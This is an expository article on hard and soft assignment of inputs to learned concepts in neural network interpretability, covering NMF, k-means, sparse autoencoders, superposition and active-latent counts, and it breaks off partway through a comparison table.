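# Hard and soft assignment of inputs to learned concepts in neural network interpretability

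## Concepts, dictionaries and two meanings of soft assignment

Concept-based interpretability tries to describe the inside of a neural network in terms a person can understand, such as "dog", "grass" or "legal language". Researchers run many inputs through a trained network, record the numbers it computes at one layer, and use an algorithm to find patterns, called concepts, that recur in those numbers. They then identify which concepts each input contains.

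Interpretability methods differ in how they assign inputs to concepts. Some assign each input to exactly one concept. Others give an input weights on several concepts at once, so a photo of a dog on a lawn scores on both "dog" and "grass". An analyst can also compute all the weights and then keep only the largest. These assignments affect later results about how many inputs contain a concept, whether further training changed it, how much it contributed to a prediction, and whether a second model has it too. Changing the assignment rule can change any of these results, even if the network stays the same.

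### Activations, dictionaries and codes

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. In a language model "one input" often means one token, a word or piece of a word read in its context. If the layer has p numbers and a researcher records it for n inputs, the result is a table A with n rows and p columns. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main extraction methods for image classifiers all try to rebuild this table from two smaller ones:

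A ≈ UVᵀ

The table V has k columns, and each column is one concept: a vector with as many numbers as an activation has, and therefore a direction in the same space. Together the k concepts form the dictionary. The table U has one row per input, and that row is the input's code, the list of coefficients saying how much of each concept the activation contains. For a single activation a with the code (u₁, …, u_k), the equation reads

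a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_kv_k

An algorithm chooses U and V to minimize the squared difference between A and UVᵀ, under constraints that vary by method.

People assign meanings to the concepts only after this procedure, usually by looking at the inputs on which each concept's coefficient is largest. In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) collected a captioning model's activations for the word "dog" across many photos and learned 20 concepts from them. To interpret each concept, they looked at the five photos that activated it most and the words it decoded to. One concept separated hot dogs from the animal. Others corresponded to black fur, brown fur, long hair, puppies, or dogs at play.

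A weighted sum is enough to turn a code back into an activation. Computing the code from the activation is harder, and methods differ in how they do it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which restates the same framework, notes that the step from activations A to codes U is non-linear for k-means (clustering that represents each point by the mean of its nearest group) and for non-negative matrix factorization (NMF, which rebuilds data by adding parts with non-negative weights). A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few active entries of a large dictionary, computes the code with its own encoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes that encoder as z = σ(Wᵀ(x − b_pre) + b), where x is the activation, z is the code, σ is a simple non-linear function, and the weights W and biases b are learned. The concepts assigned to an input therefore depend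 on how the code is computed as well as on the dictionary.

Individual neurons, the single entries of the activation, are not a reliable substitute for a dictionary because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) traced this in small artificial networks to superposition, the storing of more concepts than a layer has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse, hence the title of the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A layer could hold exactly as many concepts as it has dimensions, all at right angles, and still have polysemantic neurons if the concept directions do not line up with the neurons.

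### Where hardness enters

Hard assignment gives each input exactly one concept, while soft assignment gives it a weight for each of several concepts. An analysis can become hard when the algorithm learns the dictionary, when the analyst reads the codes, or when the analyst compares the concepts. Papers do not always say at which point this happened.

K-means uses hard assignment while learning concepts. In the notation of Fel and colleagues, each row of U must contain a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. This constraint affects the dictionary as much as the codes, because each concept must represent whole inputs on its own. Photos of dogs on grass either get their own group or join the existing group with the nearest average, because no code can combine a "dog" concept with a "grass" concept.

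Other methods learn a soft code first, then make the assignment hard by keeping only the code's largest entry (the argmax). This can be called the largest-coefficient rule. An early and clear statement of it comes from cancer research. In *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004) used NMF to summarise the activity of thousands of genes as a handful of "metagenes", then placed each tissue sample in the cluster of its most strongly expressed metagene. On 38 bone marrow samples from leukaemia patients, with two metagenes, one cluster held 25 samples of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. The other held all 11 samples of acute myeloid leukaemia and two lymphoblastic samples, which most other methods also misplace or classify with low confidence.

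The rule probably worked well there because each patient had one disease or the other, so it made sense to assign each sample to a single group. A document, however, can cover several topics. *Document clustering based on non-negative matrix factorization* (2003) represents each document as an additive combination of base topics, then assigns it to the topic with the largest value. An article on the economics of vaccination would have to go under either economics or medicine, even though its representation could include both.

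Neither NMF nor sparse dictionaries assume that one concept dominates an input. NMF requires the numbers in U and V to be zero or positive. A sparse dictionary limits how many coefficients can be active, but if the limit is 32, all 32 can be the same size. An analyst who keeps only the largest entry adds the assumption that one concept dominates. *SymNMF for Graph Clustering* describes the output of NMF as a soft clustering, which can also be interpreted as a hard one by taking the largest element.

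According to *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (2015), a factor can be read as cluster assignments only if it is row-wise sparse or nearly orthogonal. Two concepts are orthogonal if multiplying their coefficients for each input and adding up the products gives zero. Because the coefficients are non-negative, this can happen only if no input has a positive coefficient for both concepts. If every pair of concepts is orthogonal, each input therefore has at most one concept, and near-orthogonality approximates this. Without sparsity or near-orthogonality, an input may have other coefficients almost as large as its largest one.

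Researchers sometimes keep only the most active concept to make a comparison fair. Parekh and colleagues used a method related to NMF that lets several concepts be active together, and one of their test photos activates all three of "long hair", "small or puppy-like" and "black and white". Yet their main scores for how well concepts describe a test image use only the most active concept, because two of the methods in the comparison, including k-means, supply just one. This is a reasonable way to compare the methods, but the scores leave out any information in the other active concepts.

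In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) tested how much it matters whether hard assignment is used to learn a dictionary or to encode inputs with it, though their subject was image recognition, not interpretability. They learned dictionaries of 1,600 elements from tiny patches of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. One dictionary was learned with hard codes, so that each patch used a single element, and another with sparse coding, which lets a patch use several. They then used each dictionary to produce both kinds of code, and trained a simple classifier on the results.

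| How the dictionary was learned | Accuracy with hard reading | Accuracy with soft reading |
|---|---|---|
| One element per patch | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| Several elements per patch (sparse coding) | 70.8% | 78.5% |

The soft reading here gives a weight to every element whose match with the patch exceeds a threshold. Switching between dictionaries changes accuracy by less than a point, while switching the way of reading changes it by more than seven. The experiment shows that learning a dictionary and reading it are separate decisions. A dictionary learned under a hard constraint can still support a soft reading, and a hard reading can lose much of what a soft dictionary offers. The size of the effect may not carry over to interpretability, because the patches were raw pixels and the score measures how much a classifier can use, not how much a person can understand.

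Comparisons between concepts can also be hard. To test whether a method finds stable concepts, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts several times from different subsets of the data and paired them using the Hungarian method, an algorithm that matches two lists one to one to maximize their total similarity. One-to-one matching assumes that every concept has one counterpart. If "dog" in one run becomes "dog's head" and "dog's body" in the next, only one of the two can be matched with "dog". Analysts also make comparisons hard when they have a graded score for how far a concept has changed, or for how strongly it belongs to one model, but report only "changed" or "unchanged", "shared" or "specific".

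A single study can use hard assignment in all of these ways. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) changes the concepts of a model that answers questions about images. They learned the concepts with k-means, assigned each image to its most activated concept, and matched each original concept to the nearest concept in the fine-tuned model. This matching is looser than Hungarian matching because several original concepts can share the same match, but each original concept still gets only one.

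### Containing two things, or being unsure between two

"Soft" has a second ambiguity, which causes more trouble than the first because both meanings can produce the same numbers. If a code gives a photo 0.6 on "dog" and 0.4 on "grass", the numbers could describe a composition, meaning that the photo contains both, with more dog than grass. They could also be membership probabilities, meaning that the photo belongs to only one of the two groups and has a 60% chance of belonging to the dog group.

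Statisticians have for some time distinguished partial membership from uncertainty about membership. Heller, Williamson and Ghahramani (2008), in *Statistical Models for Partial Membership*, use the example of a person of partly Asian and partly European descent. They write that being certain that someone has mixed ancestry is "very different" from being uncertain what the person's ancestry is. To tell the two apart, they ask what more information would do. A DNA test could settle the uncertainty, but it would not make mixed ancestry less mixed. The *Mixed Membership Models* entry in the International Encyclopedia of Statistical Science similarly contrasts "1/4 European and 3/4 Asian ancestry" with a 25% chance of being European and a 75% chance of being Asian.

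The two readings correspond to different mathematical models. An ordinary mixture model assumes that every data point comes from exactly one cluster. It draws the cluster first and the point second, so the probability of a point x is

p(x) = ρ₁p₁(x) + … + ρ_Kp_K(x)

where ρ_k is the share of points in cluster k and p_k describes how points in that cluster spread out. Dividing one term of the sum by the whole gives the probability that x came from that cluster. Heller and colleagues change the assumption itself. They give each point a list of membership weights between 0 and 1, adding up to one, and blend the parameters of the clusters in those proportions before drawing the point.

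Two bell-shaped clusters of equal size, centred at 0 and 10 on a line and each with a standard deviation of 1, illustrate the difference. The mixture model assigns a point at 5 to each cluster with a probability of one half, but the point is very unusual under this model because it is five standard deviations from either centre. In the partial-membership model, weights of one half and one half produce a blended cluster centred at 5, so the point is as typical as possible, and its probability density is about 270,000 times what the mixture model gives it. Both models report (0.5, 0.5), but the mixture model's values express uncertainty about which cluster the point came from, while the partial-membership model's values describe a blend of the two.

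Averages over a dataset do not distinguish these cases. Heller and colleagues imagine a population that is 75% "White British" and 25% "Pakistani". Everyone might have ancestry in those proportions, or three quarters of the people might be wholly White British and the rest wholly Pakistani. Their model has a separate parameter for how mixed the individuals are, and as it approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary mixture model. Similarly, an average weight of 0.75 on "dog" across a set of photos does not show whether every photo has that weight or three quarters have a weight of 1 and the rest 0.

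Checking whether the weights sum to one does not distinguish the two meanings either. Membership probabilities always sum to one. Composition coefficients need not, since adding grass to a photo takes nothing away from the dog, but an analyst can divide any non-negative code by its total to get weights that look like probabilities. The weights in fuzzy k-means, a soft variant of k-means, sum to one by design, yet Heller and colleagues note that they express partial membership and have no probabilistic interpretation.

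The effect of the largest-coefficient rule depends on which kind of soft assignment it is applied to. With membership probabilities, only one concept is correct, and the rule picks the most likely one. If the probabilities are accurate, a pick with a probability of 60% will be wrong 40% of the time. With a composition, the rule deletes concepts that the code represents as present in the photo, and no further evidence about the photo would justify deleting them. The codes of NMF and sparse autoencoders are compositions, because they are the weights of a sum that reconstructs the activation.

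### Why dominance needs a scale

Even someone content to ask only for the dominant concept has to settle a matter of units. Take an activation made of two concepts, both of length one:

a = 0.6v₁ + 0.5v₂

Concept 1 has the larger coefficient. Now replace v₂ by a vector w that points in the same direction and is half as long. To rebuild the same activation, its coefficient has to double:

a = 0.6v₁ + 1.0w

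Concept 2 now dominates, although the activation, its reconstruction and the direction of concept 2 are unchanged. In general, multiplying any column of V by a positive number and dividing the matching column of U by the same number leaves UVᵀ unchanged, so we cannot use reconstruction quality to determine which version is right.

Brunet and colleagues remark that their assignments depend only on the relative values within each sample's code. If a sample is twice as bright throughout, all its coefficients double and its assignment stays the same. Rescaling a metagene, however, can change assignments because it changes only that metagene's coefficient in every sample.

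Which concept dominates depends on how the concepts are scaled, so the usual convention is to give every concept length one. The contribution of concept i to the activation is the vector u_iv_i, whose length does not depend on how it is split between coefficient and concept. In the example, this length is 0.6 for concept 1 and 0.5 for concept 2, both before and after the change (1.0 times one half is still 0.5). When concepts have unit length, the coefficient equals the length of the contribution. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* includes this convention in its definition of the dictionary, and Coates and Ng imposed it on all their dictionaries so that they could swap encoders freely.

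Parekh and colleagues only cap the length of each concept at one, but their method also penalises the sum of the coefficients, so at the optimum every concept in use has a length of exactly one. If such a concept were shorter, lengthening it would allow smaller coefficients, which would reduce the penalty without worsening the reconstruction.

Unit length is a good default, but some versions of NMF instead make the entries of each concept sum to one, which can reverse the ranking of concepts. Suppose a layer has four neurons and two concepts, v₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both have length one, and the code is (0.6, 0.5) as before. The entries of v₂ add up to 2, so the other convention halves v₂ and doubles its coefficient, making the code (0.6, 1.0). This convention raises the coefficients of concepts spread over many neurons relative to those of concepts concentrated on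 a few. Because the scale convention can change which concept is dominant, a report of a dominant concept is incomplete without it.

### Measuring how dominant the top concept is

Once the scale is fixed, one can ask by how much the top concept wins. Two simple measures are useful, both for codes without negative entries. (For methods that allow negative coefficients, one can use absolute values, as Khayatan and colleagues do when they rank concepts.) One is the top coefficient's share of the total, the largest u divided by Σu. The other is the effective number of concepts:

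N = (Σu)² / Σu²

If m coefficients are equal and the rest are zero, N is m, so N is 1 when only one coefficient is above zero. Economists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of competitors in a market, which is only slightly more than one when a very large firm competes with a hundred tiny ones.

For the code (0.6, 0.5), the total is 1.1, so the top share is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The effective number is 1.21/0.61, or about 1.98. By either measure, the two concepts are nearly tied. The table compares this code with a rescaled version of it and three other codes.

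| Code | Top share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.98 |
| 0.6, 1.0 (same activation, second concept halved) | 0.63 | 1.88 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5, and ten entries of 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.64 |

The rescaled code scores differently from the original, so these measures depend on the scale convention, just as the ranking does. It is useful to compute both measures because codes with the same top share can differ in their other entries. In the last two rows, the top shares are equal, but one code has a second concept as large as the top one, while the other has ten much smaller concepts. Counting non-zero entries would give eleven for the last code, which overstates how much the small entries contribute.

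The largest-coefficient rule is most fragile when the top two coefficients are nearly equal. Suppose a thousand photos all have the code (0.6, 0.5) on "dog" and "grass", and further training shifts them all to (0.5, 0.6). Each coefficient in the soft codes changes by only 0.1, but the largest-coefficient rule reassigns all thousand photos from "dog" to "grass".

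## How many concepts one activation holds

The largest-coefficient rule discards little information if a typical activation contains one strong concept and a few faint ones, but much more if it contains dozens of concepts of similar strength. Researchers can't check directly which is true of a real network, because nobody has a list of the concepts it uses. The evidence comes from artificial networks whose inputs researchers built, and from dictionaries learned from real models, where the number of concepts per activation depends partly on how researchers set up the dictionary.

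### Storing five concepts in two dimensions

The toy networks in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition compress a list of numbers and then try to restore it. Each of the n numbers in the list x gives the strength of one concept in the input. It is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network turns x into a shorter list h of m numbers and rebuilds it:

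h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores concept i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions. The network then adds b, a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with extra weight on the concepts the researchers chose as important.

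Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important concepts at right angles and drops the others. With the ReLU, the number it stores depends on how sparse the concepts are. Given five concepts and two dimensions, the network still keeps only two if all five are usually present. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

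Directions that are not at right angles interfere with each other's readings. If two concepts have opposite directions and an input contains only one concept, the other's reading comes out negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The overlap causes errors when both concepts are present, which happens less often as inputs become sparser. With five concepts, 26% of inputs contain two or more at 80% sparsity, and 8% do at 90%.

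An example with four concepts illustrates what an activation can hold under this scheme. The concepts are stored as exact unit vectors with no offsets, where A points right, B left, C up and D down.

| Concepts in the input | Activation | What the network reads back |
|---|---|---|
| A at strength 1 | (1, 0) | A = 1 |
| A and C, both at 1 | (1, 1) | A = 1, C = 1 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | (0.6, 0) | A = 0.6 |
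| A and B, both at 1 | (0, 0) | nothing |

The way this network stores concepts lets an activation hold up to two, one from each pair. If both concepts in a pair are present, the weaker one is lost and the stronger one is reduced.

The pentagon has a worse problem, because two concepts that are present can add up to a third that is absent. Its five directions, numbered in order, are 72 degrees apart. If an input contains concepts 1 and 3 at full strength, their sum points in the direction of concept 2, which lies between them, at about 0.62 of full strength. It is impossible to tell from this activation alone whether the input contained concepts 1 and 3 or a weaker concept 2, and a method that favors explanations with fewer concepts would wrongly report concept 2. Elhage and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem, in which inputs contain more concepts at once than the storage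 allows for and an activation can have several possible reconstructions.

Sparsity in these experiments describes how rarely each concept occurs, so an input can contain several concepts even when sparsity is high. With n concepts and sparsity S, an input contains n(1 − S) concepts on average. Elhage and colleagues also tried 80 concepts, for which 90% sparsity gives an average of eight per input.

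The number of concepts a layer can store is a different quantity from the number in one activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer's capacity can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if only a few concepts are active on any input. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) measures how many of the n concepts the toy network represents at all, using a formula from the same family as the effective number of concepts. Neither result gives a count for a single activation in a trained language model, and Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy findings that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

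### Counting active latents

In real models, researchers usually report L0, the average number of SAE latents active on one input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which is less than one in 100,000 for the largest.

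*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes measurements of many SAEs released by other groups, including Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries for the small language model Gemma 2 2B. In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2026), Fel, Wang and colleagues learned 32,000 concepts from DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled photos. DINOv2 represents each image as a grid of patches, with one token per patch.

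The table gives the share of variance that each dictionary explains. This is 100% if the reconstruction is perfect and 0% if it is no better than always guessing the average activation.

| Model and layer | Latents in the dictionary | Active per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1 to 34 million | fewer than 300 | at least 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 42 | 76% |
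| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 82 | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 65,536 | 118 | 88% |
| DINOv2 | 32,000 | 8 | more than 88% |

All of these counts are well above one. The two rows for layer 12 also suggest that strength is unevenly distributed, since nearly doubling the number of active latents explains only four more points of variance. (These are separately trained dictionaries, so the second is not simply the first with 40 latents added.)

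The part of an activation that the dictionaries leave unexplained can be large, and it may contain further concepts or something that does not break down into concepts at all. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied Gemma Scope SAEs to its own task prompts and found that the unexplained share of the variance ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. At layer 22, a count of active latents therefore covers only about half of the variance.

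Some active latents do not correspond to recognizable concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a family of latents that fire on more than 90% of tokens and have no clear meaning. Each one adds almost 1 to the average L0. L0 can also undercount concepts, because a latent can fail to fire when its concept is present, as happens in absorption.

### Why L0 is partly a setting

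The researcher who trains an SAE chooses roughly how many latents will be active. Fel and colleagues set the number directly, at eight per token for their DINOv2 dictionary. Templeton and colleagues instead penalized the sum of the coefficients, and the size of the penalty influenced how many stayed above zero.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between L0 and a target. For selected layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, they released SAEs with targets of 10, 50 and 150. A researcher could therefore report that the same activation holds about 10, 50 or 150 concepts, depending on which SAE they used. A higher L0 gave better reconstructions. It had little effect on automated interpretability scores, which measure whether a language model can describe when a latent fires, so those scores give little help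 in choosing between 10 and 150.

A researcher who sets an SAE to use one active latent per token will get one, whatever the network is doing. But a bad choice makes the learned dictionary worse, which gives some indirect evidence about how many concepts an activation holds. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time, and trained SAEs with different values of L0, the average number of active latents per activation. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all the true concepts. At 18, it recovered many of them but also learned some mixtures. At 5, every latent mixed several concepts.

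This mixing lowers reconstruction error. Suppose "dog" and "grass" often occur together and the SAE may use only one latent. A pure "dog" vector misses all of the grass, while a vector tilted towards "grass" captures part of both. In the experiment with L0 at 5, the SAE with mixed latents had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing exactly the right concepts and held to the same L0. Training therefore leads away from the correct dictionary when L0 is too low, and good reconstruction at a low L0 is not evidence that the concepts are right.

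The concepts in real models aren't known in advance, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing. They measured the average similarity between pairs of latents, because latents that mix some of the same concepts point in more similar directions. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Near 200, the latents were also most useful for predicting labels in a benchmark of over 100 tasks, in which a classifier may use only a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the two for layer 12 in the table above.

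An L0 of 200 is still not an exact count of the concepts in an activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that their similarity measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one, and for one Gemma layer the measure barely changes over a wide range of values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others not often enough, so a single L0 may not suit all concepts. But the damage done by small L0 values is better evidence that an activation holds many concepts than L0 itself is, because researchers choose L0 and can only observe the damage.

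### Whether small coefficients are noise

Even if 200 latents are active on a token, most could be contributing noise. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found something similar for concept vectors, which are directions that represent labelled concepts such as "car" or "joy". They scored each token by taking the dot product of its activation and the concept vector. Then they compared the scores of tokens that belong to the concept, such as the patches covering a car, with the scores of tokens from samples without the concept.

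The scores of tokens belonging to a concept mostly overlapped with those of background tokens. On a dataset of surfaces and materials, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the background, even at the best layer. In a photo of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the dog's patches scored fairly high on "person", although there was no person in the photo.

The very highest scores were much more reliable. Goldberg and colleagues decided whether an image contained a concept by checking only for tokens with these scores. They measured the results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that both false alarms and missed cases lower. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photos, they reached 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, asking the model directly. Including tokens below the top 5–10% of a concept's scores made detection worse. They attribute the effect to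 attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, and prove that under certain conditions it widens the gaps between tokens that already score high on a concept.

The result from Goldberg and colleagues is a good reason to distrust weak scores, but it gives little support to the largest-coefficient rule, because they rank tokens within one concept and the rule ranks concepts within one token. Suppose scores for "dog" usually range up to 10 and scores for "grass" up to 2, and a patch scores 3 on "dog" and 1.9 on "grass". The largest-coefficient rule picks "dog". Relative to each concept's usual range, however, "grass" is near its maximum and "dog" is low enough to be unreliable. A separate threshold for each concept would keep "grass" and drop "dog", and on other patches it might keep ten concepts or none.

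Detecting a concept somewhere in an image is easier than describing a single activation. A method can detect a car from one high-scoring patch, even if it misses the car's other patches. If the same method were used to describe what each patch contains, it would miss most of the car.

These scores also differ from SAE coefficients. A dot product with a concept vector includes interference from every overlapping concept. In the pentagon, when only concept 1 is present, each of its neighbours still gets a score of 0.31. Many SAEs remove weak readings with a learned threshold for each latent. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that most active latents in an SAE for Gemma 3 27B were not borderline. The median active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% were within 10% of their thresholds. But clearing the threshold does not prove that the concept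 is present, because training sets the threshold to balance reconstruction against sparsity.

### Testing neurons and dictionary concepts on people

These counts matter little for interpretability if people cannot recognize the concepts. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared single neurons with dictionary concepts in three online experiments, using two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 completed the study successfully.

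In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a neuron or concept, nine contrasting images on the left, and two new images in the middle. The participant had to pick the new image that shared a visual pattern with the images on the right. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on dictionary concepts.

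Colin and colleagues matched a concept to each of 80 neurons per model. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used NMF to learn ten concepts from the whole layer's activations on those images. They then used the largest-coefficient rule to choose which concept to test, picking the one that most often had the largest coefficient.

In the first experiment, if all the images on the right showed dogs and all those on the left showed monkeys, people could choose the new image without a monkey and never notice the pattern. The second and third experiments addressed this flaw by using contrasting images from the same or closely related categories.

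| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary concepts scored four to nine points higher in every comparison, and in both models they became easier to recognize in deeper layers. Neurons showed no reliable trend with depth. The dictionary concepts also influenced the classifiers' outputs at least as much as the neurons did, so the network does use the patterns that people found clearer.

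ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally interpretable when judged by their neurons, but ResNet50 was more interpretable when judged by dictionary concepts. ResNet50's concepts were spread over more neurons, which would explain why looking at neurons one at a time put it at a disadvantage.

Superposition is less clearly responsible, since each dictionary here had only ten concepts, far fewer than the layer had neurons. Dey (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that principal components were also easier to interpret than neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier. Principal components are directions at right angles to each other, so they can't outnumber the dimensions. In the abstract of their 2026 journal version, Colin and colleagues write only that ResNet50's representations are "potentially more superposed".

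The study is indirect evidence about how many concepts an activation holds. It supports describing activations with dictionary concepts instead of neurons. But participants saw only images that strongly activated a concept, and only for the concept that most often ranked first, so it is unknown whether they would have recognized the other nine, or the same concept at a low coefficient. Colin and colleagues also reviewed their trials and concluded that matching the categories had only partly fixed the original flaw.

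### Groups of concepts, and concepts with several dimensions

Fel and colleagues began their DINOv2 study with the assumption used so far, that an activation is a sum of concepts that can each be present or absent independently. They found that it did not fit the activations well. A few concepts fired weakly on almost all patches and tracked position in the image. The patches of a single image also formed smooth, low-dimensional patterns, which remained after the researchers removed position information.

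Fel and colleagues propose instead that concepts come in groups, and that a token's activation is the sum of one mixture from each of a few groups. The weights in each mixture are non-negative and sum to one. For example, the activation for an image patch showing a rabbit might add a mixture of animals, a mixture of positions and a mixture of depths. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which adds sets of points.

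Suppose, as an invented example, that one group of weights is 0.7 for "rabbit" and 0.3 for "hare", another is 0.6 for "left" and 0.4 for "centre", and a third is 0.9 for "foreground" and 0.1 for "background". The largest-coefficient rule selects only "foreground" when applied to the whole code, but selects "rabbit", "left" and "foreground" when applied to each group. If the hypothesis is right, a dominant concept might make sense within a group even where it makes none for the whole activation, though the weights within a group could still be close to equal.

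Part of the argument is mathematical. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads, so attention produces sums of mixtures. This does not show that the groups match categories a person would recognize, such as animals or depth. Fel and colleagues also found that mixtures of about ten landmark points per image could rebuild the patches at least as well as their SAE did. They present the proposal as a working hypothesis.

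Fel and colleagues also prove that activations alone generally do not determine the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. If a layer's activations filled a hexagon, one analyst could describe three groups of two concepts and report three dominant concepts per activation, while another could describe two groups of three and report two. Fel and colleagues suggest using information from inside the network, such as the outputs of individual attention heads, to determine which groups are real.

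A concept may need more than one direction. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give the example of the days of the week, which earlier work found arranged in a circle in a two-dimensional subspace of a language model's activations. Other concepts, such as whether a statement is true, seem to need only one dimension. An SAE that uses the same number of latents for every input cannot adapt to this difference.

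SAEs that give each latent a fixed threshold can use more latents for some inputs than for others, but each latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. If a network stored three concepts at lengths 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction, no such boundary could separate the middle one from the other two. Hindupur and colleagues tested several kinds of SAE on artificial data and on real activations, and found that each kind missed concepts that did not fit its assumptions. They designed a new type, SpaDE, to vary the number of latents it uses and to separate concepts that a flat boundary cannot, and it found concepts that the others had missed.

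L0 can be higher than the number of concepts an input mentions. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced in order around a circle, and an SAE covers the circle with three evenly spaced latents, one of them pointing at Monday. Each of the other six days lies between two latents, so reconstructing it takes both, and L0 is two even though the input mentions only one day. Keeping only the larger coefficient reduces L0 to one, but it gives Sunday, Monday and Tuesday the same label.

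## From k-means to sparse autoencoders: what each method lets an input contain

How many concepts an analyst finds in an input depends partly on the extraction method, because each method restricts its codes differently. A k-means code contains exactly one concept, a code from principal component analysis (PCA) usually contains every concept in the dictionary, and codes from NMF and sparse autoencoders fall in between. A 2023 paper by Fel and colleagues, which writes concept extraction as A ≈ UVᵀ, compares k-means, NMF and PCA on the same networks, so it gives some idea of what k-means loses by allowing only one concept per input.

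### One problem under different constraints

All these methods minimize the same squared reconstruction error, but they differ in what they allow U and V to be.

| Method | Concept extraction tools that use it | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | ACE | Each row of U has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else |
| PCA | A variant of ICE | The concepts in V have length one and are at right angles |
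| NMF | ICE, CRAFT | No entry of U or V is negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | | An encoder network computes U, with a limited number of non-zero entries |

ACE (Automatic Concept Extraction) cuts photos into segments of several sizes, runs each segment through the network and clusters the resulting activations. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation) applies NMF to the activations at each position in a photo. CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) applies NMF after the network has averaged the activations over positions, so its concepts contain no information about location.

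What counts as one input differs between tools. ACE allows one concept per segment, so a photo of a dog on a lawn can yield both "dog" and "grass" if the segments separate them. Segmentation can't separate concepts that occupy the same place, such as "dog" and "brown fur", so ACE can assign only one of them to that segment.

PCA constrains the dictionary but not the codes, so coefficients can be negative and almost none are exactly zero. NMF doesn't limit the number of concepts in a code either, but it can only add them together. If a concept would contribute something the activation lacks, no other concept can subtract it, so the best coefficient for that concept is often zero.

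### What one concept per input costs

Fel and colleagues ran the three older methods on the penultimate layer of three image classifiers: EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. They used ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, with 16,000 images per class, and learned a separate dictionary for each class. (ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photos per class, so the 16,000 presumably include many crops of the same photos.)

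They report five measures, averaged over the ten classes:

- **Error** is the size of the reconstruction error relative to the activations.
- **Zeros** is the share of coefficients that are zero.
- **Instability** compares concepts learned from different subsets of 1,000 images, after Hungarian matching. It is zero if the concepts are identical.
- **Distribution distance** compares the whole cloud of reconstructed activations with the cloud of real ones.
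- **Outlier score** measures how far a reconstructed activation is from the nearest real one.

| Network | Method | Error | Zeros | Instability | Distribution distance | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | k-means | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 1.76 |
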